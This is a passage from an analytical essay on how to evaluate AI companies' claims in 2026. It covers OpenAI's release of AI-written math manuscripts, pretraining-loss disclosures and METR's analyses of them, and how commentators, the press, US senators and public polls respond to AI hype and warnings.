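A month later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more to check when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It also said how many problems the model had tried, which companies rarely do. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number as about 4,000. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the problems, and the share it solved completely must be lower. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that staff had mostly used a single prompt for each problem, so the model had little human help.

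A valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed, but the failures matter for predicting what the model will do next. A mathematician who gives it similar problems should expect it to fail on about nine in ten of them, which she would not guess from the 722 papers alone. Even so, 9 percent is a remarkable success rate for research problems that nobody had solved.

The failures also affect how much computing each success took. In *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, Chen (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription. If the estimate leaves out the failed attempts, and each of those used about as much, then each success took the equivalent of about 32 hours. That would still cost little compared with a mathematician's salary.

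OpenAI warned that the collection might contain errors, and the day after releasing it, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two depended on that paper. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals publicly beside the papers.

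Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4 percent, were withdrawn within a day, but the share that are wrong could be higher. About 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes such checking among mathematicians. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. It would reject a sign error that broke the argument, so a reader who wants to rely on one of these papers only has to check that the code states the right theorem. People would have to check the proofs in the other 400 or so papers themselves. If 5 percent of those had serious errors, about 20 would be wrong.

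Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Others still have to work out which ideas are new and what else they are good for. Some researchers criticised the release because outsiders can't use the model. Outsiders can check its proofs, but they can't give it 100 problems of their own choosing and count how many it solves. To judge its success rate, they depend on OpenAI's description of the 4,000.

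OpenAI's October 2025 claim about the Erdős problems was a social media post, and an expert who read it showed that it was wrong. OpenAI was much more careful a year later. It published the proofs, the number of attempts and a warning about errors, and when a mistake turned up, the rest of the collection was still valid.

### A claim published with its data

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published data about its own rate of progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text they haven't seen. He acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but says the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

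In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the right token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, so a model that was certain and right would score 0, and one that gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. Averaging over a long text gives the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on its own private computer code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values, and reversing the formula gives the typical probability for the right token:

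| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki says came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Large advances in security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, with none of them going below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects more field-changing abilities to appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know which ones.

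Two days later METR published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

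Outsiders soon offered a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to build larger pretrained models for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this view, OpenAI was catching up, and its AI systems need not have sped up its research. More data could settle this, because the fall should slow once OpenAI has used its old ideas if it was catching up, but stay fast through 2027 if AI is speeding up the research.

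The measurements may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, a model can look worse per token without being worse at predicting the text.

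Mowshowitz also noticed that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which teach a model to reason. This may help explain why GPT-5 disappointed users in August 2025. They expected another leap like GPT-4, but GPT-5 didn't have the much stronger pretrained model that had made GPT-4 a leap.

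Loss also leaves out a great deal. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. Broad indexes of capability have not shown the sudden break that appears in the loss figures. On 5 December, METR suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

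OpenAI could gain from publishing the figures too. A steep curve may impress investors, and a limit on pretraining would leave a company free to improve its models in other ways. People who distrust OpenAI's motives can still use its numbers. Within two weeks, outsiders had calculated a trend from them, disputed its cause and pointed out what it misses.

Other companies have been less open. In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and saw a great deal of internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the report. Readers therefore know that an independent group examined the evidence, but they have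 to trust its judgement, whereas they can check the slope of OpenAI's line themselves.

OpenAI's disclosure seems to have put some pressure on Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The two companies test their models on different text, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements because the code it tested on is private, but OpenAI could let an evaluator run the same test inside the company and publish the result.

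## How commentators, officials and the public respond

Most people learn what AI companies say from columnists, reporters and politicians, and will never study a pretraining loss curve or read a share-offering document themselves. These commentators disagree about the companies and about what counts as evidence. Readers can judge a commentator better once they work out what would change that commentator's mind.

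### Five kinds of commentator

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics of AI hype. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that the term "AI" itself is misleading because it covers very different kinds of automation. They object when companies use the success of a tool with a defined job, such as text-to-speech software, to justify building a machine meant to do everything. They don't oppose technology or condemn all machine learning, as CAUT, the Canadian university teachers' association, notes in its review. In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its doomers as flip sides of the same coin. Both groups treat the technology as overwhelmingly powerful. According to a review in Scroll.in, this helps the companies keep control of its future.

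*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Bender and Hanna's standard that "extraordinary claims" require "extraordinary evidence". It is a good standard, and critics have to accept claims that meet it. Since Bender and Hanna's book went to press in late 2024, AI systems have met the standard in mathematics, with proofs that a computer can check, but not for most of what the companies promise.

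Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which transformed factories only after decades because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They think AI may matter just as much. But they distinguish a better model from a useful product, and a useful product from one that organisations rely on, so they infer little about the economy from a test score. Figures on use are more informative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024, and 24 percent used them daily. That is fast for a new technology, but looking something up with a chatbot involves far less reliance on it than letting it run a hospital ward. The main objection to this view is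 that AI could speed up AI research even if hospitals are slow to reorganise.

Safety advocates fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. In a March 2023 open letter, many of them asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They look for dangerous abilities in tests, for accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and for a proven way to make a system do what its makers intend even when it is smarter than they are. Slow adoption doesn't reassure them, because a system could escape control before most firms had learned to use it.

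Investors want to know whether a company will earn enough to justify its price, and they can settle some disputes about revenue without any opinion about AGI. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic was overstating its annual revenue rate by $8 billion. Anthropic had reported $30 billion and OpenAI $25 billion. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through partners such as Amazon, including the partner's cut, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's cut. Accounting rules allow both methods. The $8 billion figure may not describe Anthropic, because Semafor had reported the same number as the amount OpenAI would add to its own revenue by using Anthropic's method.

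Some critics on the left think the argument over hype misses who benefits. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer agree there is plenty of hype, but point out that calling something hype is only a claim about what a tool can't do. A mediocre tool can still lower wages if it is cheap enough, just as cheap furniture and fast fashion took customers from better-made goods. Talk of replacing workers advertises AI to investors and employers, but workers hear it as a threat. Blix and Glimmer also discuss the US government's use of AI to scan social media for visa holders to expel. If a government wants people to keep quiet, the system's mistakes help it, because they frighten more people into silence.

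Their argument gives workers more reason to expose hype than they acknowledge, since a threat to replace people is much weaker when everyone knows the employer can't carry it out. But if the tool can do the job cheaply, though badly, they are right that exposing exaggeration won't protect anyone's pay.

Suppose the imaginary executive announces that her system can do a junior lawyer's work. Each kind of commentator would ask her something different:

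| Commentator | First question | What should change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of hype | Who tested it, and on which tasks? | Outsiders confirm the claim on ordinary cases |
| Someone who expects slow change | How many firms rely on it, and who checks its work? | Most firms give it real cases within a year or two |
| Safety advocate | What else can it do, and can anyone stop it? | A method that reliably controls more capable systems |
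| Investor who wants to buy | Will clients pay more than it costs to run? | A rival sells the same thing for much less |
| Left critic | What happens to the lawyers' pay? | Pay and conditions improve where firms adopt it |

The system could pass the first test but fail the second, or it could make its owners rich while lawyers' pay falls. Commentators often miss one another's points because they are answering different questions.

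### What reporters repeat

Press critics say that news outlets reprint whatever companies announce. Bode jokes in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism* that one rule of the genre is never to challenge the executive, however many false promises he has made. Researchers have tested milder versions of this claim, mostly by counting who appears in the news.

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018) examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets and found that nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. It found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and that only 3.5 percent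 of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", while people from the industry were called "AI experts".

German newspapers were more balanced. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* covers ten of them from November 2022 to April 2024 and finds that scientists and businesspeople appeared almost equally often. But the coverage still drew mainly on practical knowledge of developing AI, and it included few independent assessments of how well the technology worked.

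These studies count sources and topics, which measure influence imperfectly. A reporter who spends months investigating a company will quote many of its employees, while one who copies a press release may quote a single professor for balance. None of the studies counts how often reporters checked a claim before publishing it. Researchers could measure this by taking 200 company claims and recording how many articles about each included a test result or a comment from someone with no stake in the claim.

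Newspapers add excitement of their own. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found that the Times used the image of a battle between technology giants more than the companies' own chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told a Times reporter that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". Bareis chose the 86 articles by hand from 866 search results and read them closely, so his study is better at explaining how hype spreads than at measuring how much of it there is.

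*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the largest of these academic studies, offers some evidence against the idea that the press promotes AI. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two AI models to extract the moral of each story and judge its tone. North American stories stressed risk, greed and scepticism more often than stories from the other regions, and progress or cooperation less often.

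This was mostly because North American news is negative in general. Piper and Pearman compared the AI stories with 4,000 from the same outlets that had matched the search but weren't mainly about AI. In North America, an AI story had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 41 percent for the other stories. Elsewhere, the chance for an AI story was 13 to 15 percent. North American AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for tone.

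Press coverage can be gloomy about AI and still depend on the industry. For example, an article that quotes Amodei on extinction is cautionary, but it repeats what an AI company's chief executive said.

### What senators repeat

Politicians shorten claims too. Leach sorted by theme the statements in 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings of a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators accepted three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because they stand for American values.

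Her clearest example concerns cancer. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure it, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. Blumenthal may have been speaking loosely about the future, but a listener could easily have thought that such uses already existed.

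Another of her examples is weaker. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying the AI genie was "out of the bottle", then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, as though he had picked it up from the industry. But Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, four months later. Both may have been using a common phrase. Leach also selected representative quotations rather than counting them, so she can't say how often senators dropped or kept a qualification. She gives the number of witnesses as 21 in her method but 16 in her findings, where ten of them represent industry.

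The belief that nobody can stop AI matters most when lawmakers hold it. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." As the subcommittee's chair, he could have helped make one more likely, so he was partly predicting what he and his colleagues would choose to do.

European officials have done the same. Bareis reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 extinction statement to the European Parliament that September. In May 2025 she said that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050, but would do so "already next year". Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hype. Her forecast can't be scored because "approach" is too vague, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it look less rash.

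### What the public thinks

Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, has asked Americans for years whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures up to 2025 come from Pew Research Center (2025) and the latest, from 3,488 adults, from Pew Research Center (2026):

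| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. The extinction statement also appeared in those months, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the change was due to the product and how much to the warnings. Over the next three years, companies made bolder promises and louder warnings, but the answers hardly changed. People may still have come to care more about the subject. Platformer cites a survey in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue.

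Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. Forty percent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected it to help. Adults under 30, who use AI the most, were the most pessimistic.

In the largest survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Anthropic has a stake in the answers, but it had little reason to invent a result so unflattering to AI companies.

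The same survey found that 64 percent of Americans worried about AI taking jobs, more than worried about any other harm. That figure depends heavily on the method. Anthropic showed people a list of 20 harms and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". In June 2025 Pew had asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason in their own words. Only 9 percent mentioned job losses, while 17 percent mentioned humans losing control of AI. People shown a list are reminded of harms they might not have thought of, while people answering an open question give only the first that comes to mind. Headline writers should therefore state how the pollster asked when they report what Americans fear most.

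*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first result of a monthly index by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. The index combines answers to six questions into a score from 0 to 100, and more than 7,300 adults gave AI a score of 41.8 in October 2026. Positive answers led negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

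### Distrust without disbelief

Those answers are close to AI companies' own predictions of more growth and fewer jobs. People can believe a company's forecast and still dislike the company for trying to make it come true.

Pew's June 2025 survey tested belief more directly. It asked people who had heard of AI whether, based on everything they had heard and read, AI had been "made a bigger deal than it really is", made a smaller deal, or described about right. "Bigger" was chosen by 22 percent, and each of the other answers by 38 percent. Eileen Yam, who directs the research, told podcast host Wiblin that she might have expected more people to feel saturated, since she read so many headlines about AI every day.

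Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of adults think AI is overhyped, counting those who had heard nothing about AI in the total. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even if all of the 21 percent were also in the 59 percent, 38 percent of adults would distrust the companies without thinking AI is overhyped. This assumes opinion didn't change much between the surveys, but a fair amount of change wouldn't close the gap.

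Similarly, few people in Anthropic's survey trusted the companies, yet 75 percent thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. But neither survey shows that the public believes the boldest forecasts. Someone who says AI is a bigger deal than people realise may be thinking of deepfakes or electricity bills, and most American adults didn't expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

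Companies and their critics can both misread these polls. An executive who mistakes hostility for disbelief may try to win people over with a more impressive demonstration, which could frighten them more. A sceptic who cites low trust as proof that the public has seen through the hype is also wrong, because the polls are evidence that people believe it.

### Who raised the temperature?

Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man attacked Sam Altman's house with a petrol bomb, according to the criminal complaint cited by Platformer. He then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre project, and left a note that read "no data centers".

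Altman published a response that afternoon, with a photograph of his husband and baby. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that he welcomed good-faith criticism. But he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and hoped for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

Platformer condemned the violence and then asked who had first raised tensions. It quoted Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI, Musk's remark about summoning a demon, and Amodei's statement in January that "humanity needs to wake up". It argued that the public's dislike of AI was "co-created by the people building the systems". Altman had also recommended working through democracy, and Platformer replied that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill limiting its liability for serious harm. Casey Newton, who wrote the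 column, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Newton is right that Altman helped to spread the fear he wanted to calm. It is much harder to say whether such language causes violence. Two attacks are too few to show a pattern, and the note in Indianapolis was about data centres, which people also oppose because of noise, water and power bills. Altman's appeal was more consistent than Newton suggests, because a person can describe a grave danger calmly. But Altman didn't keep his language calm for long. By July he was saying that we are in the singularity, and in September he backed the call for a slowdown.

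That month Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than most executives do. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, though X counts repeat views, so the number of people was smaller. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the companies were "in full panic" about losing control of the politics.

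A warning can change the views of people who choose to listen to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after one talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity's existence rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most. They may have learned something, or they may have had fewer arguments to set against a good speaker's.

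### Three misreadings

The most common mistake in commentary on AI is to treat a company's motive for making a claim as proof that the claim is false. In the memo where she disputed Anthropic's revenue, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's story was based on fear, restriction and a belief that "a small group of elites" should control AI. She wrote that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Anthropic had just restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Even if Dresser's description of Anthropic was accurate, the model might still have been dangerous, and finding out required testing it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that she had Anthropic's story wrong and that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing their rival.

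Others treat sincerity as proof. VandeHei and Allen contrast a manager who finds AI modestly useful with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day and spends evenings discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. To such employees, they write, this is "a clear reality, not hype". They also give a good reason to listen to staff, who see new models before the public does, but early access is little help in predicting the end of humanity. Representative Don Beyer came closer to treating sincerity as proof when he hoped that "warnings like these" would help his colleagues see the need for broad regulation. Coxon had revealed no new facts about AI, only how worried he was. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a better argument for regulation, and its strength didn't depend on Coxon leaving his job.

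A third mistake is to treat one company as the whole industry. Bareis writes that "the very CEOs" responsible for developing AI became the ones stressing its catastrophic risks. That is true of Altman, but Bareis's list of 17 figures also includes Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who have mocked such fears, and leaves out Amodei and Hassabis, who share them. He also describes many people on the list as followers of both accelerationism and effective altruism, although the two movements disagree about whether to slow AI development.

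News coverage encourages this mistake. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a commercial study of 12,000 articles from 2025, found that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent, while Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders. That year, Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law. OpenAI sent a sheriff to subpoena one of the bill's advocates at home, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was influencing non-profits. A reader who relied on news coverage might still conclude that "the industry" asks for regulation and then fights it.
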